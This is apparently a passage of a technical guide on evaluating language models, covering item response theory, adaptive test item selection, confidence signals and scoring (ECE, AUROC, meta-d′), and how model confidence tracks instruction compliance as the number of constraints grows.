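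The difficulties come from a calibration in which many models answer the same items. In the simplest method, every item has the same discrimination and the average ability is set to zero. If a share *p* of the models' answers to an item are correct, its difficulty is roughly log((1 − *p*)/*p*). An item that 80% get right has a difficulty of −1.4, and one that 20% get right has a difficulty of 1.4.

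These numbers depend on which models were used for calibration. An ability of 1.6 may mean 1.6 standard deviations above the calibration group's average, but it isn't measured in task units such as constraints or hours. If every calibration model fails an item, the formula gives it infinite difficulty, so the calibration can't show how much better a future model must be to pass it.

Calibration can also expose faulty items. Zhuang and colleagues describe an earlier study of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in which items with negative discrimination were mislabelled much more often. Weaker models do better than stronger ones on such items, often because the official answer is wrong.

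### Choosing the most informative item

Once the difficulties are known, a computerized adaptive test can choose each item based on the answers so far. It does for a bank of existing questions what staircases and QUEST do for a load that the tester can set. The usual rule is to pick the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of ability:

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

Suppose the current estimate is 1.0 and four items remain.

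| Item | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 68% | 0.49 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.0 | 27% | 0.79 |
| D | −1.0 | 2.0 | 98% | 0.07 |

The test chooses C. A's difficulty matches the model's ability exactly, but A discriminates so poorly that five items like it would provide about as much information as C alone. D discriminates as well as C, but the model will almost certainly get it right.

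The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If earlier items provided 4.0 units, the standard error is 0.50, and adding item C lowers it to 0.46. A correct answer to C would raise the estimated ability from 1.0 to about 1.3, while a wrong answer would lower it only to about 0.9, because the model was already likely to fail C. B would be the best next item either way.

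### How much adaptive item selection saves

Zhuang and colleagues note that running one model on the full HELM benchmark can take over 4,000 GPU hours or cost more than $10,000. They argue that adaptive testing greatly reduces the number of items needed and should become the norm for AI evaluation. Earlier researchers used item response theory to pick a fixed, representative subset of a benchmark. Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al., 2025) instead selects items during the evaluation.

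Those methods need answers that are either right or wrong. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of a summary. It kept the S-shaped curve for the expected score, *μ*, and assumed that individual scores vary around it with variance *k* × *μ* × (1 − *μ*). The tester estimates *k* from the calibration data. A score with a tenth of the variance of a pass/fail result has a *k* of 0.1 and gives about ten times as much information per item. In a test of instruction following, the score could be the share of constraints satisfied.

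Balkır and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks covering summarisation, translation, question answering and picking out names and similar details in a text. The method concentrates on models that are close together and stops once it can rank every neighbouring pair with enough confidence. Using 2% of the items, it produced rankings with an average correlation of 0.75 with those from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for the same number of randomly chosen items. If there are no ties, the method put about 88% of pairs in the right order and random selection about 81%. Pairs that the method ranked with high confidence were in the right order 99% of the time.

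The 2% doesn't include calibration, which took 68 full runs in each experiment because 17 models answered every item at four temperatures. Each later evaluation saves about 98% of a full run, so the method reduces total computation only after roughly 70 models, as Balkır and colleagues also calculate. A company that tests every new version of its model could reach that number quickly, but someone comparing three models for one project would save money only if the benchmark's calibration data were already available.

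### Combining load and difficulty

A psychophysical test can measure a single model, as Kutomanov's did, because the tester knows the load of every prompt. It gives a threshold in units that a developer can use, but it requires a task that can be made harder without changing in other ways. Item response theory works with almost any kind of question, but many models must answer the same questions. Its simple versions also assume that a single ability explains the results. If some models are good at counting words and others at avoiding letters, no single order of difficulty will fit them all.

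The two approaches can be combined when the tester has both a load for each item and answers from many models. Nguyen and Fithian describe the steps in general terms:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model from the answers, ignoring the load.
2. Fit a curve that predicts difficulty from the load.
3. For each model, find the load whose predicted difficulty gives it a 50% chance of success.

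The second step tests how well the load tracks difficulty. Suppose ten models answer the same 200 prompts, which have between 1 and 20 constraints. If the estimated difficulty rises steadily with the number of constraints, a threshold of 12 constraints is useful to a developer. If the curve is flat from 6 to 10, a model whose threshold moves from 6 to 10 has barely improved. If prompts with the same number of constraints vary widely in difficulty, something else about them affects difficulty more. Nguyen and Fithian's plot includes a reference line for a load that explains half the variation in difficulty, and they suggest checking whether the fitted curve is at least as steep. METR's human times pass this check overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes.

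A poor scale can still preserve the ranking of models. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, the abilities from their model matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show very accurately which models are more capable, even where its minutes and hours are wrong.

The combined method can also reduce the need for calibration. Normally, testers must first run every item in an adaptive test on many models, which makes it hard to keep the items secret and to use new ones each time. If the load predicts difficulty well, a tester can write a new prompt with 12 constraints and estimate its difficulty from the curve before running it on any model. The estimate will be less precise than one from calibration because it doesn't account for what is unusual about that prompt.

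## Choosing a confidence signal and scoring it

The tests so far measure whether a model succeeds. A tester can also measure whether the model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, which matters to anyone who plans to check only the low-confidence answers by hand. The tester must first choose which output to treat as confidence, which event it should predict, and how to score the match between them.

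### Where the confidence comes from

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the confidence, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) calls this a strong standard baseline. For longer answers, testers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

average log-probability = (1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token)

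Here *L* is the number of tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average log probability is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 71%. If we didn't divide by *L*, a long answer would nearly always look less certain than a short one.

Average token probability takes almost no extra computation, but some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. It also depends on how natural the wording is. An essay that breaks a ban on commas can consist almost entirely of probable words, and a single comma hardly changes an average over 300 tokens.

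The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence. A prompt in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) requests "the probability (0.0 to 1.0) that your current response/action is correct". *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) has the model state its confidence before it answers. The order should stay the same throughout a test, because the model can draw on the finished answer only if it states its confidence afterwards. In a related method, the tester asks the model whether its answer is right and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the confidence score.

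A third signal is agreement between repeated answers. The tester asks the same question, say, ten times and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence score. This works for short answers but not for most compliance tests, because two product descriptions can obey the same rules without sharing a sentence. The tester could compare the checker's verdicts instead of the texts, but those verdicts already give the pass rate, so the tester wouldn't need the model's confidence.

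A model can also abstain by saying that it can't do the task. On the constraint that bans a letter, Vasileva classed 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures as refusals, but only 3 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628. In these refusals, the model said the task was infeasible and used the forbidden letter while explaining why. A plain failure count doesn't distinguish GPT-5.2's warnings from DeepSeek's undetected mistakes. But abstention is binary, so it can't rank the answers that the model does give.

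Finally, researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from that activity.

### One constraint or all of them

Asking whether an answer is "correct" is ambiguous when the prompt contains ten instructions. If GPT-4o had stated 85% confidence on every ten-instruction prompt in ManyIFEval, its confidence would have matched its average accuracy on a single instruction but been 64 points higher than its rate of following all ten.

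The question should therefore name the event, for example "What is the probability that your answer satisfies every instruction?" This is the all-pass criterion, which *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) also uses to define instruction following. For the per-constraint rate, the tester needs to get a separate confidence for each constraint and compare it with that constraint's verdict. Multiplying these confidences usually underestimates the probability that the whole answer passes, because failures tend to occur together.

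The same issue arises on a larger scale with agents. The benchmark in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* doesn't mark individual turns as right or wrong, so the study could only compare confidence over a whole run with whether that run succeeded. This comparison doesn't show whether the model was less confident at the step that went wrong.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate. Confidence sensitivity is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts and satisfy every constraint in 60 of them.

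| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 54 |
| B | 80% | 40 | 6 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Although Model B is badly overconfident, a user who accepts only the answers it gives with 95% confidence gets a 90% success rate.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

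ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. Model A's ECE is 0. Model B's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.29, so by this measure A is far better.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of successes above a cutoff (the hit rate) against the share of failures above it (the false-alarm rate), for each cutoff the tester could use to count an answer as confident. For Model B, a cutoff between 80% and 95% gives a hit rate of 54/60, or 90%, and a false-alarm rate of 6/40, or 15%.

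The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 (chance) for Model A and 0.875 for Model B. The tester can recalibrate Model B by reading its "95%" as 90% and its "80%" as 15%, which reduces the ECE on these answers to 0 and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Recalibrating can't help Model A, because the model gives every answer the same confidence.

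Real models can differ in the same way. On one benchmark in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.109 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's had 0.257, so the newer model was much better calibrated. But its AUROC was lower (0.587 compared with 0.694). The paper does not use ECE to mark the best methods, because some methods get an ECE near zero by giving every answer nearly the same score.

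Another of its comparisons shows that the best signal depends on the model:

| Model | Stated confidence: AUROC | ECE | Agreement over 10 samples: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.774 | 0.260 | 0.870 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.882 | 0.138 | 0.909 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.827 | 0.196 | 0.919 | 0.036 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.895 | 0.036 | 0.865 | 0.132 |

Agreement between answers was the better confidence signal for three of the models, but it required ten times as many answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking the model how confident it was worked better on both measures.

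### Does confidence predict compliance?

Most research on confidence uses questions with a known answer. *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether confidence predicts compliance. The study tested six confidence signals and a probe on four small models that are now old. The signals included stated confidence, the model's own verdict on its answer and several scores based on token probabilities.

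The researchers began with IFEval but found its results hard to interpret. Passing and failing answers differed in length, which affects token probabilities. Answers also differed in quality, and a model may be unsure whether its essay is good but sure that it contains no commas. So the researchers built controlled sets that reduced these differences, one with obvious violations and one with subtle ones.

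The existing signals performed poorly, particularly on subtle violations. The probe did better, so the models' internal activity contained some information that their stated confidence did not, but even the probe was inadequate in the harder cases. This is discouraging for threshold tests, because answers near the threshold often miss only one or two constraints. The models were much weaker than current ones, though, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would do.

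Probes don't always perform best in later work. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid certain ingredients in recipes, which raised compliance from 4% to 90%. A probe's predictions of whether the model would avoid an ingredient were only 6.4 percentage points better than guesses based on how often it avoided that ingredient overall. The model's own reports were more accurate than the probe. The labels were ambiguous, since a recipe can comply simply because the dish never needs the ingredient. These constraints came from training rather than a prompt, so the study doesn't contradict Heo and colleagues, but it is a reason to compare several signals before choosing one.

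Training can also improve stated confidence. *Confidence Before Answering* introduces a method that trains a model to state its confidence before it answers. On the paper's mathematics, coding and other tests, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.78 with this method, compared with 0.52 to 0.64 for an ordinary model.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists have a more detailed way to separate sensitivity from willingness to say yes. Signal detection theory assumes that each stimulus produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Suppose a model reads 200 finished texts, half of which obey an instruction, and says whether each one does. Its hit rate is the share of compliant texts it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of non-compliant texts it accepts. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some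 aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate))

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. *d*′ is the sensitivity, and *c* is the position of the criterion. A negative *c* means the model is biased towards "yes".

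| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| Strict | 64% | 2.5% | 2.32 | 0.80 |

The two models distinguish compliant from non-compliant texts equally well, but the strict one needs more evidence before it outputs "yes", like the cautious listener in a hearing test.

If the model also rates its confidence in each verdict, the tester can calculate meta-*d*′, which is the *d*′ an ideal observer would need to produce the same relationship between confidence and correctness. The M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the verdicts, and 0.7 means some of it was lost.

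Servajean and Servajean measured this on three tasks, each with two possible answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

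Their results also show a weakness of AUROC, which closely followed *d*′ across the nine combinations of model and task (rank correlation 0.9). GPT-5's and DeepSeek's AUROCs changed significantly from task to task, although their M-ratios did not. An easier task gives the model more evidence, which improves its confidence ratings as well as its answers. A falling AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a model has become worse at using the evidence it has, which matters when a tester measures confidence as load rises.

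### Temperature

Rewards and penalties move a person's criterion but should not change sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature has the same effect on a language model. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven temperatures, 168,000 trials in total. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the answer.

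Raising the temperature from the lowest setting (0.1) to the highest (2.0) made the criterion less lenient and increased the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. The AUROC rose even though accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%, because higher temperatures spread out the probabilities and so separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. In Cacioli's view, the analogy between temperature and reward fails because a reward leaves the stimulus unchanged, whereas temperature changes the answer that the model is rating.

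So a tester shouldn't rely on temperature to change only how cautious a model is. Instructions about risk came closer to doing this in the experiments by Servajean and Servajean. When the prompt said that one of the two answers was high-risk, GPT-5 moved its criterion away from that answer in every task, and the other two models mostly did the same. But these instructions sometimes changed *d*′ too, by up to 41% for GPT-5. In Cacioli's experiments with small models, a cautious system prompt made the two chat models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity, but barely moved the criterion.

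### Why the M-ratio fails for free text

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), a second paper by the same researcher, applied the M-ratio to trivia questions like these, but later versions withdrew the results. The current version, from July 2026, explains the mistake, and the explanation applies equally to compliance tests.

In a two-choice task, *d*′ comes from a table that compares the true category of each text with the model's verdict, and meta-*d*′ comes from a second table that compares the correctness of each verdict with the model's confidence. With an open-ended question, the model writes an answer, so there is no true category or yes/no verdict to put in the first table. The original analysis used right and wrong answers as the two categories and confidence as the verdict, which made the first table the same as the second.

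For instance, Model B's confidence in the earlier example has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, which gives a "*d*′" of 2.32. Calculating meta-*d*′ from the same two rates also gives 2.32, so the ratio is 1. A model with rates of 55% and 50%, whose confidence is almost useless, gets 0.13 for both and also has a ratio of 1.

With several confidence levels, the ratio can differ slightly from 1, but only because confidence varies more among right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratio ranked models almost exactly by this difference in spread and didn't measure how efficiently the models used their evidence.

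A compliance test on free text has the same structure. The model writes an essay and a checker passes or fails it, so there is no two-choice decision from which to compute a separate *d*′. Testers should therefore not report an M-ratio for it. They can report one if the model instead judges finished texts, as in the example with the lenient and strict models, but that task measures how well the model checks compliance, which may differ from how well it complies.

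Some reviews still repeat the withdrawn results. For example, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites Cacioli's claim that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders.

### What still works

AUROC remains usable because it needs only a confidence value and a verdict for each answer. Cacioli also recommends an information measure, which gives the share of the uncertainty about success that confidence removes:

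information share = (entropy of success − entropy remaining once confidence is known) / entropy of success

Model B succeeds 60% of the time, so the entropy of its outcomes is 0.97 bits when confidence is ignored. The entropy is 0.47 bits among answers given with 95% confidence and 0.61 among those given with 80%, for a weighted average of 0.53. Confidence therefore removes 46% of the uncertainty for Model B, compared with none for Model A. In small samples this measure comes out too high by chance, so the tester should shuffle the confidence values many times, recalculate the measure each time and subtract the average of these results from the original value.

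In Cacioli's test of four models, this share ranged from 15% for Gemma 2 9B to 30% for the base version of Llama 3 8B. It put the models in the same order as AUROC, so AUROC alone would have been enough there. Dividing by the entropy adjusts for differences in success rate but doesn't remove the effect of task difficulty that the M-ratio was designed to handle.

The most practical measure is the gain in accuracy from keeping only the more confident half of the answers. Accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base Llama model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. Llama gained more, but Gemma's final accuracy was still higher, so a developer who can send the other half to a person should look at final accuracy as well as the gain.

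Cacioli also corrected the grading. The original scoring program often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third of the four models on the information share. The perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and informative confidence also disappeared on one of the two question sets and weakened on the other. The March study used the same faulty scorer, so its conclusion that Mistral was more sensitive than Llama 3 Instruct no longer holds.

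Temperature hardly changed the information share for three of the four models when grades were corrected and temperatures ranged from 0.3 to 1.0. Only the base Llama model's confidence became much more informative as temperature rose. The larger effects in March came from a wider range of temperatures and a different measure.

### The scale offered to the model

Stated confidence also depends on the scale the model is given. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

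This clustering limits what a tester can measure. If two thirds of the answers share one confidence value, no cutoff can separate the good answers in that group from the bad. ECE also becomes unreliable, because most bins are nearly empty and a small change in bin boundaries can move a large cluster from one bin to another.

Dai and Wang then tried different scales. A range of 0 to 20 gave the best results for all six models and for a seventh. It raised GPT-5.2's meta-*d*′ from 1.84 to 1.92, and the shorter scale still did better at higher temperatures in the two models they checked. A range of 60 to 100 was much worse, with a meta-*d*′ of 1.38 for GPT-5.2. With an unusual range of 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's responses were well outside the limits.

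Some of these differences may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang rescaled every confidence rating to run from 0 to 1 and counted an answer as confident if its rating was above 0.9, or above 0.95 in a second version. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so a model that wrote 95 on both would fall below the 0.9 cutoff on the second without changing its behaviour. Their M-ratios also have the problem that Cacioli described, because their formulas take both *d*′ and meta-*d*′ from the same table of confidence and correctness. Comparing the AUROC on each scale would avoid both problems.

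The evidence for clustering is much stronger than the evidence that 0–20 is the best scale. Other work suggests that the best format varies. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models rated their confidence in their translations, either as a number or as one of six verbal categories. The numbers took at most 11 different values. When the models rated whole words, the numerical format caught more of the errors for Llama 3 70B, while the verbal format caught more for Aya 23.

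A tester can pilot two confidence scales on a few hundred answers, plot how often the model uses each value, and keep the scale with the higher AUROC. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) recommends screening confidence data for validity before any analysis, as clinicians do with questionnaires. If a model gives the same number to nearly every answer in the pilot, the tester needs a different signal.

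## Finding the load at which confidence stops tracking success

Checking only the low-confidence answers works as long as the model is more confident in its good answers than in its bad ones. As constraints accumulate, that difference may disappear before or after compliance does. A tester can find out which happens first by recording confidence during an ordinary threshold test.

### Two failure points for confidence

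The procedure adds little to a fixed grid:

1. Run a grid of loads with new prompts at each one, say 200 per load.
2. After each answer, ask the model for the probability that the answer satisfies every instruction. Record this number next to the checker's verdict.
3. Plot the success rate and the mean confidence against load on one chart. The gap between the lines is the model's overconfidence.
4. At each load separately, calculate the AUROC, the probability that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure.

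The results give two failure points. The overconfidence point is the load at which mean confidence exceeds the success rate by a set margin. The separation point is the load at which the within-level AUROC falls to a set value. The example below uses a margin of 20 percentage points and an AUROC of 0.6. Neither cut-off is standard, so a tester should choose both before the test and report them with the results.

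Suppose an invented model answers 200 prompts at each of six loads and always states a confidence of either 95% or 80%.

| Constraints | Passes rated 95% | Failures rated 95% | Success rate | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 175 of 184 | 8 of 16 | 92% | 94% | 2 points | 0.73 |
| 4 | 152 of 164 | 16 of 36 | 82% | 93% | 11 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 128 of 140 | 27 of 60 | 70% | 92% | 22 | 0.73 |
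| 10 | 86 of 96 | 52 of 104 | 48% | 90% | 42 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 56 of 64 | 85 of 136 | 32% | 91% | 59 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 33 of 38 | 130 of 162 | 19% | 92% | 73 | 0.53 |

If the developer needs 80% of answers to pass, linear interpolation gives a compliance threshold of 4.3 constraints, an overconfidence point of 5.7 and a separation point of 15.6. Mean confidence never drops below 90%.

Between 5.7 and 15.6 constraints, the stated confidence is much too high but still useful. With ten constraints, 62% of the answers given with 95% confidence pass, compared with 16% of those given with 80% confidence. A developer who knows this can discard the 80% answers and treat 95% confidence as a 62% chance of passing. With 20 constraints, the pass rates are 20% and 14%, so sorting the answers by confidence hardly helps.

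Mean confidence stays near 92%, so the overconfidence point, where confidence exceeds success by 20 points, is effectively just a compliance threshold of about 72%. The order of the failure points depends on the cut-offs. With a 50% cut-off, the compliance threshold is 9.6 constraints, which is higher than the overconfidence point.

The model may also be estimating its chance of satisfying a typical constraint rather than the whole list. As Xu and colleagues added constraints, the per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40% while the all-pass rate fell. Keeping confidence constant would have been right for single constraints but not for whole answers. To check for this, a tester can ask for the model's confidence in one named constraint as well as in the whole answer. If the two are about the same, the model probably isn't allowing for the length of the list.

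### Why pooled answers mislead

Pooling all 1,200 answers in the example gives an AUROC of 0.65, which understates how well confidence tracks success on prompts with up to ten constraints and overstates it on longer ones.

Pooling questions can also produce a high AUROC when confidence scores can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a confidence score of 1. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5, which is chance, for each question separately.

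A constraint test would show the same pattern if a model's confidence fell with the number of constraints and depended on nothing else. Confidence would then predict success across loads, because the model fails more often when there are more constraints. But a developer whose prompts all have twelve constraints would see the same confidence on every answer, successful or not.

The researchers found a milder version of this in real models. They had five open models answer competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions many times each, and compared four confidence scores based on token probabilities. Averaged over the question sets, every score in every model separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at the latter. Token probabilities near the start of a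 response already carried information about the question's difficulty, while information about whether the answer was right came mostly near the end. Confidence that a model gives before answering may therefore mainly reflect how hard the task looks.

Even that sense of difficulty can be coarse, identifying the hardest tasks but barely distinguishing the others. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated how hard they found each task in an experiment with a graduate economics exam. Their accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the next quarter and 38% in the hardest.

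Prompts with the same load still vary in difficulty, so a model can raise its within-level AUROC by recognising the harder ones. This is reasonable if the developer wants to know which answers to check. A developer who wants to pick the best of several answers to one prompt needs a stricter test, which samples several answers to each prompt and computes a separate AUROC for each prompt.

Averaging over different kinds of task can also hide failures. One of the 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) had an overall AUROC of 0.712. Its AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485 on natural science, slightly worse than chance.

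### How human studies hold accuracy constant

Psychologists usually want to compare people, but people who find a task easier tend to give more informative confidence ratings for that reason alone. Many experimenters therefore use a staircase to adjust the task's difficulty until each person is right about 71% of the time before comparing their ratings, so that any remaining difference isn't due to one person finding the task easier.

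But a staircase keeps changing the difficulty, which can inflate estimates of how well people judge their own accuracy. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, illustrate this with an extreme case. Half the trials show nothing, so people guess and get 50% right, and the other half are so obvious that everyone gets them right. Overall accuracy is 75%, the same as on a moderately hard task. But anyone can give low confidence on the empty trials and high confidence on the obvious ones, so everyone appears to have excellent insight.

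Rahnev and Fleming then looked for the same effect in data from an existing experiment. The 31 subjects with usable data had each made 500 judgments about which of two intervals contained a patch with higher contrast, rating their confidence on a six-point scale. For each subject, the researchers calculated five measures of confidence sensitivity or efficiency, including AUROC. They did this first for the contrast the staircase had used most often, then for that contrast and its two neighbours, and finally for all contrasts together.

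People did the task about equally well in all three sets of trials, but every measure of how well their confidence tracked their accuracy rose as the range of contrasts widened. From the single contrast to the full range, AUROC rose by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.178. The increase was larger for people whose staircases had varied more, and it remained when the researchers used equal numbers of trials. They recommend testing at a single level or, failing that, analysing each level separately and averaging the results.

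For language models, this means using the staircase only to find the right load. Suppose one model passes 71% of prompts with 6 constraints and another passes 71% with 14. The tester can then give each model 200 new prompts at its own load and compare the two AUROCs. Reusing the staircase answers would mix loads and probably inflate the AUROC of the model with the more erratic staircase.

Matching accuracy across list lengths also helps explain why AUROC falls within one model. In the invented example, success drops from 82% to 19% between 4 and 20 constraints, so the lower AUROC could be a side effect of the harder task. A tester can keep success near 70% by using easier constraints in the longer lists. If AUROC still falls, list length is a more plausible cause, though the change in constraint type could also matter.

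### When nearly every answer passes or fails

An AUROC needs both successes and failures, and its precision depends mostly on the rarer of the two. With two constraints, the invented model fails only 16 times, so the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from about 0.60 to 0.85. If four more of those failures had received a rating of 95%, the AUROC would have been 0.60, and the tester would have concluded that confidence fails to track success at the easiest load. Collecting 50 failures at that load would take about 625 prompts.

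The same thing happens at high loads, where successes are rare. The separation point is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 19 constraints. For a given budget, estimates are best at loads where the model passes about 15% to 85% of prompts. Outside that range, a tester can still report overconfidence, because that requires only the success rate and the average confidence.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave each model 108 two-choice trials but could estimate AUROC for only some models, because the others made too few errors. It concludes that stronger models need harder cases. Those models still changed their confidence with the strength of the medical evidence. This shows that their confidence responded to difficulty, but testing whether it would also flag wrong answers requires more errors.

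Too little variation in confidence causes a similar problem. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave 87% to 97% of questions the top confidence rating. Their AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, slightly better than chance, but all of that advantage came from the few questions they rated lower.

AUROC can also be high simply because failures are visible in the transcript. *Confidence Comes from Experience* compared agent tasks in which failure is visible with tasks in which it is not. In the shopping simulation WebShop, the environment prints a score after each purchase, and 30% to 60% of the transcripts still contained it when the model stated its confidence. The average AUROC for stated confidence was 0.95 in WebShop and 0.72 in AppWorld, where a failed attempt usually looks like a successful one. In a constraint test, refusals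 and unfinished answers are visible failures, so the tester should also calculate AUROC without them. Otherwise, a high value may show only that the model can tell when it has refused.

### Statistical decision confidence

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested confidence within levels on simple visual tasks. They asked whether the scores behind a model's answer measure the evidence for it or are only a rough preference that happens to predict success.

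Their standard comes from a theory in neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. It assumes that an observer never sees the true strength of a stimulus, Δ, but only a noisy version of it:

*d* = Δ + noise

The observer picks one answer if *d* is positive and the other if *d* is negative. Confidence is the probability that this choice is right given *d*, and it increases as *d* moves farther from zero.

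Nobody can observe *d* directly in a language model, so the researchers used the logit difference instead. A logit is the score a model computes for each possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. When a task has two possible answers, the sign of the difference between their logits shows which answer the model favours, and the size of the difference shows how strongly.

The models had to identify which of two noisy patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. The same picture always produces the same logits, so repeating it would add no variation. The researchers instead made many pictures with the same stimulus strength but different irrelevant details, such as the noise pattern or the circles' positions.

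The theory predicts four patterns, which the researchers call signatures:

- **Psychometric curve:** The model chooses an answer more often as the picture favours it more strongly.
- **Signed evidence:** The logit difference moves steadily in the same direction as the stimulus.
- **Prediction at fixed strength:** Among equally hard pictures, the model is right more often when the logit difference is larger.
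- **Folded X:** As pictures get easier, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones.

The folded X is the least intuitive. An easy picture normally produces strong evidence for the right answer. The model gets it wrong only when noise outweighs that evidence, usually by a small margin, so errors on easy pictures should come with low confidence.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, showed all four patterns on all three tasks. Its psychometric curves were smooth but not always centred. In the size task, the lower circle had to be about 6% wider before the model chose it half the time. In the contrast task, stimulus strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit difference alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926.

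Kumaran and colleagues tested whether logit differences predicted right answers when strength was held roughly fixed. They sorted the pictures into four groups by difficulty and fitted a logistic regression that controlled for group. Larger logit differences still went with more right answers in every task. Each group covers a range of strengths, so differences in difficulty within groups could explain a little of this effect.

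Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3 mostly gave the same results, although Gemini did only the contrast task. In that task, Gemma 3's confidence on wrong answers stayed flat when it should have fallen. The researchers left out Gemma 4's size task because its accuracy was only 51%, mostly due to a strong bias towards one answer. Gemini reasons before it answers, which pushes the logits to extremes once it has written its conclusion, so the researchers cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer then.

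The patterns also appeared when Qwen recalled which of two cities has more people. It was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs, and the AUROC of its logit difference was 0.59. That confidence would already have failed by the cut-off in the invented example, so confidence can show the predicted patterns without being useful for sorting answers. Gemma 3 gave similar results on this task, and its logit difference predicted success almost as well after the researchers also controlled for the exact ratio of the two populations.

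### Letting the model withhold answers

The researchers next tested whether a model acts on this signal. They showed Qwen its earlier answers in the contrast task and told it to send each one to the user, or abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being right.

Qwen's original accuracy was 92.2%. It abstained on 87.7% of trials, and 99.95% of the answers it sent were right. Out of every 1,000 answers, it sent about 123, and withheld about 800 right ones and 77 wrong ones.

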